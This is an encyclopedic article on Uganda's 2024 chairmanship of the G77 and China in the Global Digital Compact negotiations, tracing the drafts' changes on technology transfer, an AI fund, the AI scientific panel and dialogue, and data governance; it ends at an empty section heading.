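# Uganda's 2024 chairmanship of the G77 and China in the Global Digital Compact negotiations

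## The bloc, its Ugandan chair and the Kampala summits of January 2024

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, data and artificial intelligence (AI) that United Nations (UN) member states adopted on 22 September 2024. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future (the Pact), the main document of the Summit of the Future, which the UN held in New York that month. Uganda chaired the Group of 77 and China throughout 2024, so its diplomats spoke for the UN's largest coalition of developing countries in the negotiations.

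Seventy-seven countries founded the G77 on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. They wanted to negotiate jointly on trade and development, and the group's members still do so on most economic issues at the UN. China supports the group politically and financially but does not consider itself a member, so the bloc is called "the G77 and China".

Sources disagree about the Group's size, but 134 is the better figure for 2024. The G77 itself gives that number, counting 133 countries plus China. The figure of 135 adds Mexico, a founder that left in 1994 when it joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Prensa Latina, the Cuban news agency, reported in September 2023 that a summit in Havana had approved Mexico's return. But Mexico's foreign ministry, in a statement carried by China Daily, said it would first study the Group's agenda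 and only then "present its request to participate". Mexico has not appeared on the Group's published list since, and *Die G77 und der schwierige globale Dialog in den UN* (Novoselova and Baumann, 2026) still counts 134 members.

### How the Group reaches a position

The Group has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. But the Assembly adopts most of its texts without a vote, so the bloc's influence in a negotiation depends on whether its members stay united. Novoselova and Baumann, researchers at the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, interviewed diplomats from the Group and from Western states to find out how the bloc maintains that unity.

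The Group takes every decision by consensus, a rule its ministers set in 1979. A position can pass without every member agreeing with it, as long as none still objects. Diplomats negotiate these positions in meetings, and members must attend to have a say because the Group accepts no written input. It also keeps no minutes that an absent delegation could use to brief its government, and it has no working groups by theme or region. One diplomat from a member state called the procedure "medieval". Small missions cannot staff all the meetings, and the interviewees estimated that only ten to thirty members actively shape the Group's positions.

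Some of those members have more influence than others. Novoselova and Baumann describe a circle of "like-minded" states, including Cuba, Egypt and China, that has something close to a veto. Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) describes how China went from silent observer to "big brother" of the Group over a decade. Smaller members tolerate this because other members may block one of their proposals but support the next. The habit of supporting each other's requests also produces long lists, such as the ministers' 2025 declaration, which has 439 paragraphs.

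Cuba and its allies, for example, keep economic sanctions imposed without UN authority high on the Group's agenda. The Group calls these sanctions "unilateral coercive measures" and raised them in its statements of 12 February, 29 February and 5 April 2024 on the Compact, although many of its members are not under sanctions.

Consensus in the Group can also fail. During the talks on the Pact, the Group did not negotiate as a bloc on the chapter about youth and future generations because its members could not agree on gender. In Rome, its official candidate for a committee of the UN's food agency once lost to a Western candidate, although the Group had the votes to win.

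The chair rotates each year between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The country holding it calls and moderates the Group's meetings and speaks for the Group elsewhere, with help from a small permanent secretariat at UN headquarters. It has little formal authority beyond that, and the members negotiate the wording among themselves. Novoselova and Baumann found that a chair's influence depends heavily on personality. They credit South Africa's inclusive leadership in 2015 with a decisive part in the agreement on the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). They list Uganda with Cuba, Pakistan and Palestine as recent chairs that had strained relations with the global North. This judgement is about countries, based on interviews with unnamed diplomats, and does not show how the Ugandan team handled the Compact.

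Uganda handled only part of the bloc's preparation. The Group has separate chapters in other UN cities, and Indonesia convened the Geneva members on 22 February to discuss the Compact, according to a statement in *G77 and China Informal Consultations on the Global Digital Compact (GDC)* (2024), from Iran's mission in Geneva.

### The Compact and its calendar

Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, drafted the Compact and ran the talks: Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, a country that itself belongs to the Group. Namibia and Germany did the same job for the Pact. The first full text of the Compact, the "zero draft", had five objectives: closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, a safe and open digital space, data governance, and the governance of emerging technologies including AI. Numbered revisions (Rev. 1, Rev. 2 and so on) followed it.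 The main dates of 2024 were these:

- **1 April:** the co-facilitators send the zero draft to member states, as IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024) records.
- **5 April:** they present it in New York.
- **12 April:** the date they set for the first reading, in which delegations go through the text section by section.
- **16 May:** they present Rev. 1.
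- **July:** after further revision, states object to a text that would have counted as agreed had everyone stayed silent.
- **22 September:** the General Assembly adopts the Compact with the Pact, after a dispute over a Russian amendment.

### Two summits in Kampala

Uganda began its year as chair by hosting two summits back to back. The first was for the Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of about 120 states that grew out of Cold War neutrality. Most of its members also belong to the Group. At the UN, the Movement coordinates mainly on political and security questions, while the Group handles economic ones and took on the Compact.

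The Third South Summit followed on 21 and 22 January. The South Summit is the Group's highest decision-making body. It had met only twice before, in Havana in 2000 and in Doha in 2005, and the Group had planned to hold the Kampala meeting in 2020. Cuba had held the chair in 2023. Its vice-president, Salvador Valdés Mesa, handed over to Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, according to Museveni's party, the NRM.

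In *Address by H.E. Yoweri Kaguta Museveni, President of the Republic of Uganda*, Museveni (2024) listed six priorities for the year: the 2030 Agenda, climate and biodiversity, tax cooperation, development finance, illicit financial flows and, last, "strengthening digital cooperation". He included the Summit of the Future among the UN negotiations that mattered to the Group in 2024, but did not mention the Compact by name. Global Issues' *Guterres urges G-77 and China to drive momentum for global governance reform* (2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did name the Compact and hoped the Summit would adopt it. He also reminded his audience that a new expert body had already made preliminary recommendations on AI governance.

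The leaders' joint text, G77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), mattered more later because it gave the negotiators in New York a mandate from heads of state. Its paragraphs on technology come after long passages on Palestine, debt and development finance. They build on the Havana summit of September 2023, which Cuba had devoted entirely to science, technology and innovation. In Kampala, the leaders welcomed the Havana declaration.

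The leaders made their boldest request in paragraph 103, where they called for "consideration of an international technology framework" that would include the Compact, give developing countries preferential access to relevant advanced technologies, and steer global research towards breakthroughs useful for the SDGs. This stopped short of calling for the framework itself, but it went well beyond the usual appeals for training and aid. The Group's negotiators repeated the request almost word for word in New York three weeks later.

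On data, the leaders recognised in paragraph 105 that no multilaterally agreed approach to data governance existed, and asked for a global response in which all countries would take part as equals. They did not say what such an approach should contain. In paragraphs 93 and 94, which go slightly further, they agreed on more investment in digital public infrastructure (shared systems that can run public services for a whole society), which governments and companies could build on open standards and open-source software. They also accepted that "data free flow" was important for making such systems work together, so long as it respected applicable law, a position open both to governments that want data to cross borders and to those that want to keep it at home.

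Paragraph 106 is sharper, rejecting "technological monopolies" and other unfair practices. It adds that states that dominate information technology should not use their advances as tools for the "containment and suppression" of other states' legitimate development. The leaders named no country, but the wording resembles Chinese complaints about American export controls. In paragraph 17 they also adopted the "community of shared future for humankind", a signature phrase of Chinese diplomacy under Xi Jinping. This fits the interviewees' account of China's influence in the Group, though many other members have their own reasons to dislike technological monopolies.

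The leaders gave AI half a sentence at the end of paragraph 104, which is about connectivity and digital divides. They urged conditions that would ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence", treating AI as one more technology to which poorer countries lacked fair access. They did not discuss who should govern it or through which institution, so the diplomats in New York had little guidance from Kampala on those questions. Paragraphs 107 and 108 are more conventional appeals for investment, skills and help in joining the digital economy.

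The leaders looked forward to a Compact that would bridge the digital divide, negotiated in an "open, transparent and inclusive intergovernmental process" (paragraph 109). They wanted it to build on existing agreements, above all those of the World Summit on the Information Society, or WSIS (paragraph 110). This UN summit met first in Geneva in 2003, where it produced a Plan of Action for spreading information technology. It met again in Tunis in 2005 and produced the Tunis Agenda, which deals with financing and internet governance and led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly open discussion. Developing countries value these texts because they put development at the centre and set out separate roles for governments, companies and civil society, with public policy on the internet reserved to states. A Compact that ignored WSIS could have weakened both points. The General Assembly was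 also due to review WSIS in 2025, and the leaders kept that review in mind as another place to pursue the same aims (paragraphs 92 and 111).

### The Ugandan team in New York

Museveni left the work to "my team, led by the Permanent Representative in New York". This was Adonia Ayebare, Uganda's ambassador to the UN since March 2017, according to Pulse Uganda's *Museveni appoints Adonia Ayebare to Cabinet* (2025). He trained as a journalist and worked for more than ten years with mediation teams in Burundi, Somalia and Sudan, according to his official biography, *The Permanent Representative*, from Uganda's UN mission. He also directed the Africa programme of the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, and advised the African Union's mission to the UN on peace and security. His background was in conflict diplomacy rather than digital policy. He handed the chair to Iraq on 13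 January 2025, according to G77's *Statements by the Chair of the Group of 77* (2025). New Vision's *Museveni presides over swearing-in of three new ministers* (2026) reports that he took the oath as foreign minister on 11 August 2026. At his first briefing, he recalled that he had started at the ministry as a third secretary, according to allAfrica's *I'm Here to Fix Issues At Foreign Affairs, Ayebare Says* (2026).

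Ayebare's colleagues delivered the Group's statements on the Compact. Godfrey Kwoba, the deputy permanent representative, read the one of 12 February, published as G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). (Nearly all such statements by the Group share this title, so only the date distinguishes them.) Marvin Ikondere, a third secretary, which is one of the most junior diplomatic ranks, read the G77 statements of 29 February and 16 May. He had also read the G77 statement of 7 February on the Pact's chapter about science, technology and digital cooperation, so he seems to have been the team's regular speaker on the subject.

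The speaker on 5 April is harder to identify. In Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-made transcript, Eneström gives the floor to "Uganda" without naming the delegate. The delegate began by remarking on the "tremors and shakes" of an earthquake that had just hit the New York area.

Ayebare handled the ambassador-level meetings on the Pact himself. In his G77 statement of 16 April, he gave one paragraph to digital matters, asking for better connectivity, digital skills and guaranteed transfer of technology and knowledge to developing countries. He also told the Pact's co-facilitators that he wanted a concise text, but with enough detail on the key proposals "so that it remains meaningful".

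### What the bloc asked of the process

The Group argued over how states would negotiate the Compact before it argued over the content. Kwoba set out most of its procedural requests in his statement of 12 February. He welcomed the role of companies, civil society and technical experts in the 2023 consultations, but insisted on a "Member State driven process throughout". On 29 February, Ikondere asked what level of participation these non-state participants would have in the coming months. The Group largely got its way on this. States did the line-by-line reading, while the co-facilitators let everyone else submit written input and attend separate update meetings, the first on 24 April, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch No.4* (2024).

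Kwoba also asked for enough time between readings, particularly between the release of the zero draft and the first reading, and for a clear explanation of what would happen after the third. He wanted this because small delegations have to consult experts in many ministries at home, and the Group's 134 members must then agree on a single position in meetings they can influence only by attending. A tight calendar favours delegations with large staffs and, within the Group, the ten to thirty members who would have written the position anyway.

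The co-facilitators' timetable left eleven days between the release of the zero draft and the start of the first reading, so on 5 April the Group asked them to postpone the reading. In the same statement, the Group called the draft "action-oriented, coherent and well-structured", so the request does not look like an attempt to stall. According to Digital Watch's summary, the reading was still set for 12 April when the meeting ended. The timetable was somewhat flexible, since IISD describes a first reading spread over three meetings in April and May, although Eneström had told delegates that she hoped to finish in one.

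Some of the Group's members commented on the draft without waiting for the Group to coordinate. Singapore spoke directly after Uganda on 5 April, on behalf of a group of small states, and Global Policy Forum quotes it as "encouraged" by the draft's comprehensive roadmap. A chair cannot stop the bloc's members from also speaking through other groups.

The last request was for a shorter text. Kwoba had asked for a "concise, action-oriented outcome", and on 16 May Ikondere thanked the co-facilitators for cutting the text "from more than 70 pages to 13 pages" without changing much of the substance. But CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* describes the zero draft as 13 pages long too, so the 70 pages were probably a working version that included the amendments delegations had proposed during the first reading. If so, the co-facilitators had only brought their draft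 back to its original length, by leaving out much of what states had tried to add. Ikondere noted that they had made an effort to include several of the Group's key points, and said that the Group would have to examine the text more closely to see whether its main objectives had survived.

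## Capacity-building, technology transfer and money

The Group's first objective was "means of implementation", the UN term for the money, technology and training that developing countries need to carry out what they agree to. In its 5 April statement on the zero draft, the Group asked the co-facilitators to strengthen this idea throughout the text and treat it as a "cross-cutting aspect in all objectives". The sections on data and AI, like the one on connectivity, would then have to offer poorer countries practical help.

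In his G77 statement of 12 February, Kwoba complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper, a summary of the 2023 consultations, did not mention the transfer of technology and knowledge to developing countries, although the Group had raised it repeatedly. Ikondere had made a similar demand for the Pact five days earlier.

The Group based its argument on the Compact's own targets. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* proposed connecting the 2.6 billion people who were still offline. By 2030, speeds would be at least 10 megabits per second everywhere, and basic broadband would cost less than 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent of each population. At least 80 per cent of people would have basic digital skills. Most of this work would fall to developing countries, and the Group said they would find the targets "challenging" without means of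 implementation. It also complained that the draft left unclear who would be responsible for its many commitments.

The Compact is non-binding, so a country that missed a target would face no penalty. But the zero draft provided for annual progress reports and a high-level review every two years, where poorer governments might have had to explain why they missed targets they could not afford to meet.

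### Targets and the means to meet them

The Group made some progress in the first two revisions. In Rev. 1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the co-facilitators wrote that connecting everyone would require "increased financial investments in developing countries", where the zero draft had only "significant and aligned investments". In June, they added a sentence to paragraph 2 of Rev. 2 saying that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". "Predictable" is the most useful of the three adjectives, because a ministry can hardly hire teachers or plan a network with money that may stop the following year.

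The co-facilitators removed the sentence about two weeks later, in the July version, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). But they added a principle, in paragraph 8(l), that states would "enhance partnerships" so that developing countries receive "the required means of implementation", including finance, capacity-building and technology.

In form, this was close to what the Group had requested in April, since the principles apply to the whole Compact. It also committed states to act, whereas the June sentence had described a need without saying who would meet it. But states would commit only to improving partnerships, and the text no longer required the means to be adequate and predictable.

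The co-facilitators also weakened the targets. They dropped the 10-megabit minimum in June. In July they replaced the broadband price target with subscriptions "accessible to the widest section of the population", and the figures for digital skills with "maximum coverage". Rev. 3 kept one financial target, a 50 per cent increase in funding for data on sustainable development. The gap between the targets and the means to reach them had narrowed, partly because the targets were now less demanding. It is unclear whether the Group regretted this. In April it had welcomed the "measurable commitments" but also asked where the figures came from and why the co-facilitators had chosen them.

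### Technology transfer and its two qualifiers

On 5 April the Group objected most sharply to the "excessive caveating" of technology transfer with the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". It said this went beyond the 2030 Agenda and was "unacceptable".

The argument for the qualifiers is that private companies own much of the technology, so a government that promised to transfer it would be promising something it does not own. It could force the owners to share, but they might then invest less in new technology or keep their best products out of the countries concerned. "Voluntary" rules out forced transfer, and "mutually agreed terms" lets the buyer and seller set the price and conditions. The United States has defended both phrases at the UN for years. Paragraph 17 of the zero draft follows similar reasoning: good laws and policies support innovation and investment, along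 with "voluntary transfer" of technology.

The Group answered that developing countries can already buy technology on commercial terms, so a commitment to transfer it on those terms would give them little new. Kwoba therefore asked for transfer "on favorable terms" and repeated the Kampala summit's call for preferential access to advanced technologies. In the G77 statement of 7 February on the Pact, Ikondere also wanted states to recognise that flexibility in intellectual property rights would be important in future global shocks. The two sides disagreed about whether governments should do anything to make technology cheaper or easier to obtain than it is on the market.

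The comparison with the 2030 Agenda only partly supports the Group. Target 17.6 of the Agenda already refers to sharing knowledge "on mutually agreed terms", so that phrase was not new. But target 17.7, on environmentally sound technologies, combines the qualifier with a promise of better-than-market conditions. It calls for transfer "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". Neither target contains the word "voluntary". The zero draft included both "voluntary" and "mutually agreed terms" but did not promise better-than-market conditions.

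The Group got "voluntary" removed from the passage in Rev. 1, but "mutually agreed terms" spread to other passages. The zero draft mentioned technology transfer in three places and attached conditions only in paragraph 17. In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators added "on mutually agreed terms" to all three mentions, in paragraphs 18, 19 and 21(e), and they kept it there in Rev. 2. The phrase appears four times in Rev. 3 because the new principle on means of implementation also includes it. None of these passages offers favourable terms or preferential access.

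This was probably a net loss for the Group. "Voluntary" and "mutually agreed" overlap heavily, since an owner who must agree to the terms can usually refuse the deal. Removing "voluntary" so changed little, while two passages that had been unconditional now had a condition. The adopted Compact also makes technology transfer subject to mutually agreed terms.

### Sanctions

The Group's demand on sanctions, which it calls "unilateral coercive measures", is part of the same argument. Sanctions can stop a country from buying equipment, software or online services even when it has the money and a willing seller. On 12 February Kwoba counted them among the "major structural impediments" that keep developing countries from new technologies, and he wanted the Compact to address them. He also listed an end to unilateral economic, financial or trade measures among the Group's priorities.

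The governments that impose such sanctions, chiefly the United States and its European allies, consider them a lawful tool of foreign policy. If they accepted the Group's term, they would be conceding that their sanctions are coercive.

The Group made this demand more gently than its demand on technology transfer, at least in public. On 5 April it said that it "would have appreciated more emphasis" on obstacles including these measures, but did not call their absence unacceptable. It was possibly gentler because sanctions matter a great deal to only a few of its members, while technology transfer matters to nearly all.

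No draft from April to July mentions sanctions in its commitments. The Group got more general language instead. In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators added a commitment to an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all", almost exactly a phrase the Group had used on 5 April. A government under sanctions could cite this, but so could a small company shut out of an online marketplace. In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators moved the text closer to the company's case by adding that the environment should enable smaller businesses "to access and compete in the digital economy". In Rev. 3 they added a commitment to keep supply chains for digital products "stable and resilient", which could also be used to argue against export controls, although it does not mention them.

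The Group did better on a related complaint. Kwoba had asked for an end to "technological monopoly", and from Rev. 1 onwards the principles state that nobody can be fully included in the digital economy without "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is blunt for a UN text, and companies as well as states can cause the problem it describes.

### A fund for AI

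Only one proposal, a global fund for AI, had a sum of money attached. It came from the co-facilitators' zero draft, and the Group had not requested it in its statement of 12 February. On 5 April the Group called the draft's proposals on AI "a good basis" without mentioning the fund. In the same statement it warned against new UN bodies that did not fill a real gap, because they would cost money when the UN was short of cash. The fund avoided most of that problem because it would depend on voluntary contributions.

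Under the zero draft, the fund would pay for data sets, training and the computing power to run existing AI models on local data. It would also promote uses of AI that serve the SDGs. The proposal then shrank with almost every version:

| Version | Provision on a fund | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | The Secretary-General establishes a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
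| Rev. 1, May | The same fund | Initial $100 million at launch in 2025 |
| Rev. 2, June | A fund for AI only, with a progress report within 12 months | None |
| Rev. 3, July | No fund, but an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" | None |
| Adopted text, September | A request for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take a proposed fund into account | None |

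Even the original $100 million was small, about four cents for each of the 2.6 billion people without internet access. It could have paid for initial work in some countries, and a working fund might have attracted more money, but it would not have closed the divide that the Compact describes.

In July the co-facilitators also changed who was expected to fund AI capacity-building. Rev. 2 had encouraged "increased public and private investment", which Rev. 3 replaced with "increased investment, particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". States still promised to support AI training, access to open models and affordable computing power in developing countries, but they committed no money of their own.

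The General Assembly endorsed the purpose of the fund just before the co-facilitators dropped the fund from their draft. On 1 July 2024 it adopted, without a vote, a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building that China had drafted and more than 140 states had co-sponsored. The Assembly encouraged states to help developing countries build their own abilities in AI, but it created no fund. Ten days later the co-facilitators circulated Rev. 3, which left out the fund they had proposed in April. Nearly every government could agree that poorer countries needed help with AI, but they did not agree on how to pay for it.

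Alison Gillwald, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, told the South African news site TechCentral that South Africa and other countries had held out for a "solidarity fund" for AI development. She also pointed out that no such fund existed for infrastructure. That is a more basic problem than the loss of the AI fund, because people without electricity or an internet connection cannot use AI models, however cheap they are.

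The holdouts recovered a little on AI finance. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, reports that Rev. 4, which the co-facilitators circulated in late August, differed only slightly from Rev. 3. But the adopted wording on AI finance, in paragraph 63, is firmer than July's. States "request" the financing options, where before they had only invited them. They also ask the Secretary-General to take into account the recommendations for a "Global Fund on AI" by his High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts. This returned the fund to the text, though only as an idea to consider. The paragraph also applies the word "voluntary" to the money, a qualifier that the Group had removed from technology transfer in May.

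### The money since 2024

Guterres delivered the options in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0), which have unreliable electricity and hardly any expertise, to "AI developers" (tier 4), which build their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

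The Compact relies on private investment, but Guterres wrote in the report that returns on capital in tier 0 and 1 countries are often too low to attract enough private money once investors allow for the risk. He suggested that these countries begin with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest online, and that domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid should pay for it. For the Group's poorest members, this supports the argument it made in 2024 that the market will not provide the means of implementation without outside help.

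Guterres also revived the fund on a much larger scale. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025) gives an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the figure in the zero draft. Over two to four years, this would help some countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 and some others reach tier 2. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. The steering committee would include donors, UN bodies, representatives of recipient countries and other participants.

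Guterres's suggestions for raising more money all depend on goodwill. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, cryptocurrency exchanges could contribute, and development banks could finance projects jointly with the fund. Even at the higher rate, the platforms would need $2 trillion of such transactions to raise $1 billion. He also proposed bonds backed by donors' future pledges, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

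The Compact does not oblige anyone to take up any of this. The UN's online tracker lists paragraph 63 as *Objective 5.9* and gives it a single milestone, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, which is marked "completed". Meeting that milestone did not require any money to reach developing countries.

In February 2026, seventeen months after the Compact's adoption, Guterres was still calling for the fund's creation. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", according to UN India. He set the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and described this as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion a year. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026) reports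 that he said in the same speech that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", although his plan for the fund depends partly on voluntary gifts from technology companies and philanthropists.

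## The AI panel, the AI dialogue and data governance

The Group said more about who should make the rules for AI than about their content. In the G77 statement of 7 February 2024 on the Pact, Ikondere asked for "the full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on the international governance of AI. He said little about the dangers of AI beyond its possible misuse, for example by criminals. Five days later, Kwoba repeated the request in the G77 statement on the Compact and added that the UN should have the leading role.

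These two requests support each other, because every state has a vote in the General Assembly. Much of the international work on AI was then taking place in smaller forums, such as the G7 and the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted in November 2023. Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI later looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

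### The separate resolution of March 2024

The Group also worried that states would settle the question of AI before the Compact talks reached it. In February the co-facilitators circulated an outline in which the section on emerging technologies was only a "placeholder pending ongoing discussions". The United States was then leading talks on a General Assembly resolution on AI. In the G77 statement of 29 February, Ikondere asked the co-facilitators to explain the placeholder. He called the resolution talks "preliminary attempts" to start a discussion and insisted that they "should not preempt" the Compact talks.

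The Group had good reason to prefer the Compact to the resolution, which the United States had drafted and which dealt only with AI. In the Compact negotiations, the Group could bargain over AI together with data, money and technology transfer.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 21 March. 王 (2026) reports in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (in Chinese) that it was the Assembly's first on AI. The resolution covers the use of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and creates no new institution. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, civil society groups complained that it called only for "stronger partnerships" to close the digital divide, when funding was urgently needed.

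The resolution did not pre-empt the Compact. Eleven days after the resolution's adoption, the co-facilitators circulated a zero draft that repeated its wording on safe, secure and trustworthy AI but went much further by proposing a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and a fund.

### Where the panel came from

The Group accepted the idea of an AI panel, but the evidence does not show that it proposed one. Although it fought hard over the panel in 2025, its public statements from February to May 2024 contain no request for one. In February, Kwoba criticised the co-facilitators' issues paper for suggesting new review mechanisms. In the G77 statement of 5 April, the Group welcomed the AI proposals in the zero draft but remained cautious about new bodies in general. Ikondere did not mention the panel in the G77 statement of 16 May on Rev. 1.

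Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to a recommendation by the High-level Advisory Body. This is broadly right, but the co-facilitators had put both a scientific panel and a policy dialogue into their draft on 1 April 2024, more than five months before the Advisory Body recommended them in its final report of 19 September. They could have drawn on the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, which had already proposed regular expert assessments of AI's direction. The Group was open to drawing on the Advisory Body's work, since Ikondere had said on 29 February that the final report might contain "important recommendations" for the Compact.

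### Equal participation, draft by draft

The co-facilitators' first version of the dialogue did not meet the Group's demand for equal participation. In the April zero draft, they invited experts from companies, universities and civil society, and officials from "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Only a handful of countries, most of them rich, had such an institute. The dialogue would also promote safety standards developed through the national AI Safety Summits, in which most of the Group's members took no part.

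In Rev. 1, the United Nations draft of May, the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts. They made a larger change in Rev. 2, in June, which describes a dialogue that "brings together Member States", whether or not they have specialised offices. In that draft they also first required "balanced geographic representation" on the panel. They kept that phrase in Rev. 3, in July, but opened the dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders" alongside governments.

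| Draft | Scientific panel | Dialogue | UN's role in AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | Reports every six months and early warnings; no rule on geography | Yearly, for experts inside and outside government | "central" |
| Rev. 1, May | Also covers other emerging technologies; no fixed timetable | Yearly contact group of government experts | "vital" |
| Rev. 2, June | AI only; yearly reports; geographic balance | Yearly, for member states, with input from others | "critical" |
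| Rev. 3, July | Geographic balance; no fixed timetable | Governments and others; no fixed frequency | "important" |

The adopted Compact includes both bodies and the requirement of geographical balance. Geographical balance is probably as close as a scientific panel can come to the equal participation of all countries, since it cannot seat an expert from each. The Group did less well on the role of the UN. It had asked for that role to be described as "leading", but the co-facilitators never used the word. By July they had settled on "important", although they added that the UN would help in "shaping" AI governance. In earlier drafts, the UN would only have supported or enabled the work.

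### From international rules to "approaches"

Data governance means the rules on who may collect, store, use and transfer data. On 29 February Ikondere, speaking for the Group, said there was "a need for formulating international rules" on data governance and data protection that would reflect the interests of all countries. He wanted data to cross borders in ways that "maximize development gains", and he wanted to avoid monopolies, because a few large companies could collect data everywhere and keep most of the profit. On 5 April the Group added that data flows should be "orderly" and in line with international law.

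These wishes are hard to reconcile because international rules would also bind the Group's own governments, and Kwoba had asked the co-facilitators on 12 February to reaffirm each state's right to govern the digital sphere within its jurisdiction. The Group never said in its public statements what the rules should contain, which probably made it easier for 134 governments to agree to support them.

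The Group welcomed the zero draft's heading, "Advancing equitable international data governance", which it had wanted. But the draft also committed states to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a concept Japan introduced in 2019, under which data should cross borders freely as long as recipients protect privacy and security. In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators removed that phrase and came closest to what the Group had asked for. They proposed talks on "a framework for international data governance", to begin in the Assembly session that opened in September 2024 and reach consensus by 2030. They also wrote that fragmented regulation had contributed to "asymmetric concentrations of data".

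The next two drafts weakened this. The June draft changed the framework to "arrangements" and allowed the talks to begin as late as the 2026–27 session. In July the co-facilitators replaced the talks with a working group and deleted the sentence on concentrations of data. They also reduced the UN's part from "a key role" in harmonising data governance to "a role" in capacity-building.

The data governance heading changed along with the content. In June it lost the word "international" and became "equitable and interoperable data governance". In July it became "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches". *Interoperable data governance*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, shows nearly the same heading in the adopted text. Interoperable approaches can differ as long as they work together, so a state can accept this aim without accepting common rules.

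The Group did gain two phrases in July. Data would flow across borders "to mutual benefit", which was close to the Group's April wording, and the working group could consider "sharing the benefits of data".

Not all advocates for developing countries wanted stronger international commitments on data flows. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, argued in its *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024) that states "must retain their ability to regulate cross-border data flows". It wanted the passage on these flows to focus on sharing practices and understanding each other's laws. It also recommended deleting a reference to intellectual property from the section on data privacy because it feared the reference could limit access to knowledge.

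The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change, but the United States has since argued openly for the narrower approach. Its delegates told the working group in May 2025 that data governance belonged at the national level and that it should share information and build capacity instead of writing universal principles, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The practical case for this view is that countries have very different privacy laws, so a single set of rules might suit none of them or take many years to agree. The Group replies that without common rules, the countries and companies that already hold most of the data will keep setting the terms.

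### The working group on data

In the adopted Compact, states ask the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up the working group. The group should report to the General Assembly by its 2026–27 session. Its recommendations, which states did not promise to adopt, "may include" fundamental principles of data governance, ways of making data systems work together, the sharing of benefits, and safe data flows.

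In March 2025 the Commission's bureau settled on a working group of 27 states and 27 non-state members. Seventeen of the states belong to the bloc, including China, India, Brazil and Cuba, but Uganda has no seat. Business and civil society have eight seats each, academia seven and the technical community four. The group works by consensus, so the bloc cannot use its majority among the states to impose a text.

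The members spent their first two meetings on the terms of reference. They rejected the Commission's draft and started again. The United States opposed any reference to the 2030 Agenda or the SDGs, although the Compact refers to both many times. Canada, Switzerland and Austria joined Indonesia, Brazil and Ecuador in wanting to keep the Compact's wording, so this was not simply a dispute between North and South. In July 2025 the members avoided the problem by citing the Compact's paragraph on the working group without repeating its contents. They also agreed that the chair could record disagreements in a note.

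The group then divided its work into four tracks, each led by one government and one non-state member. The four governments, Tanzania, Indonesia, Brazil and Ecuador, all belong to the G77. By September 2025 the secretariat had produced a synthesis report for each track, each based on 23 to 31 written contributions. The report on principles identifies the main trade-offs, including the one between national sovereignty and free data flows, but does not resolve them.

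The work has taken longer than the members planned. Their timetable ended with a sixth meeting in April 2026. In March they were still discussing the report's structure, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, and UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists a further meeting on 4–5 November to prepare the report. A zero draft exists, and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, quotes a line from it on the need to coordinate the governance of data and AI. More than two years after the Group asked for international rules, it has a forum for discussing principles, but no rules have been agreed.

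### Who chooses the scientists

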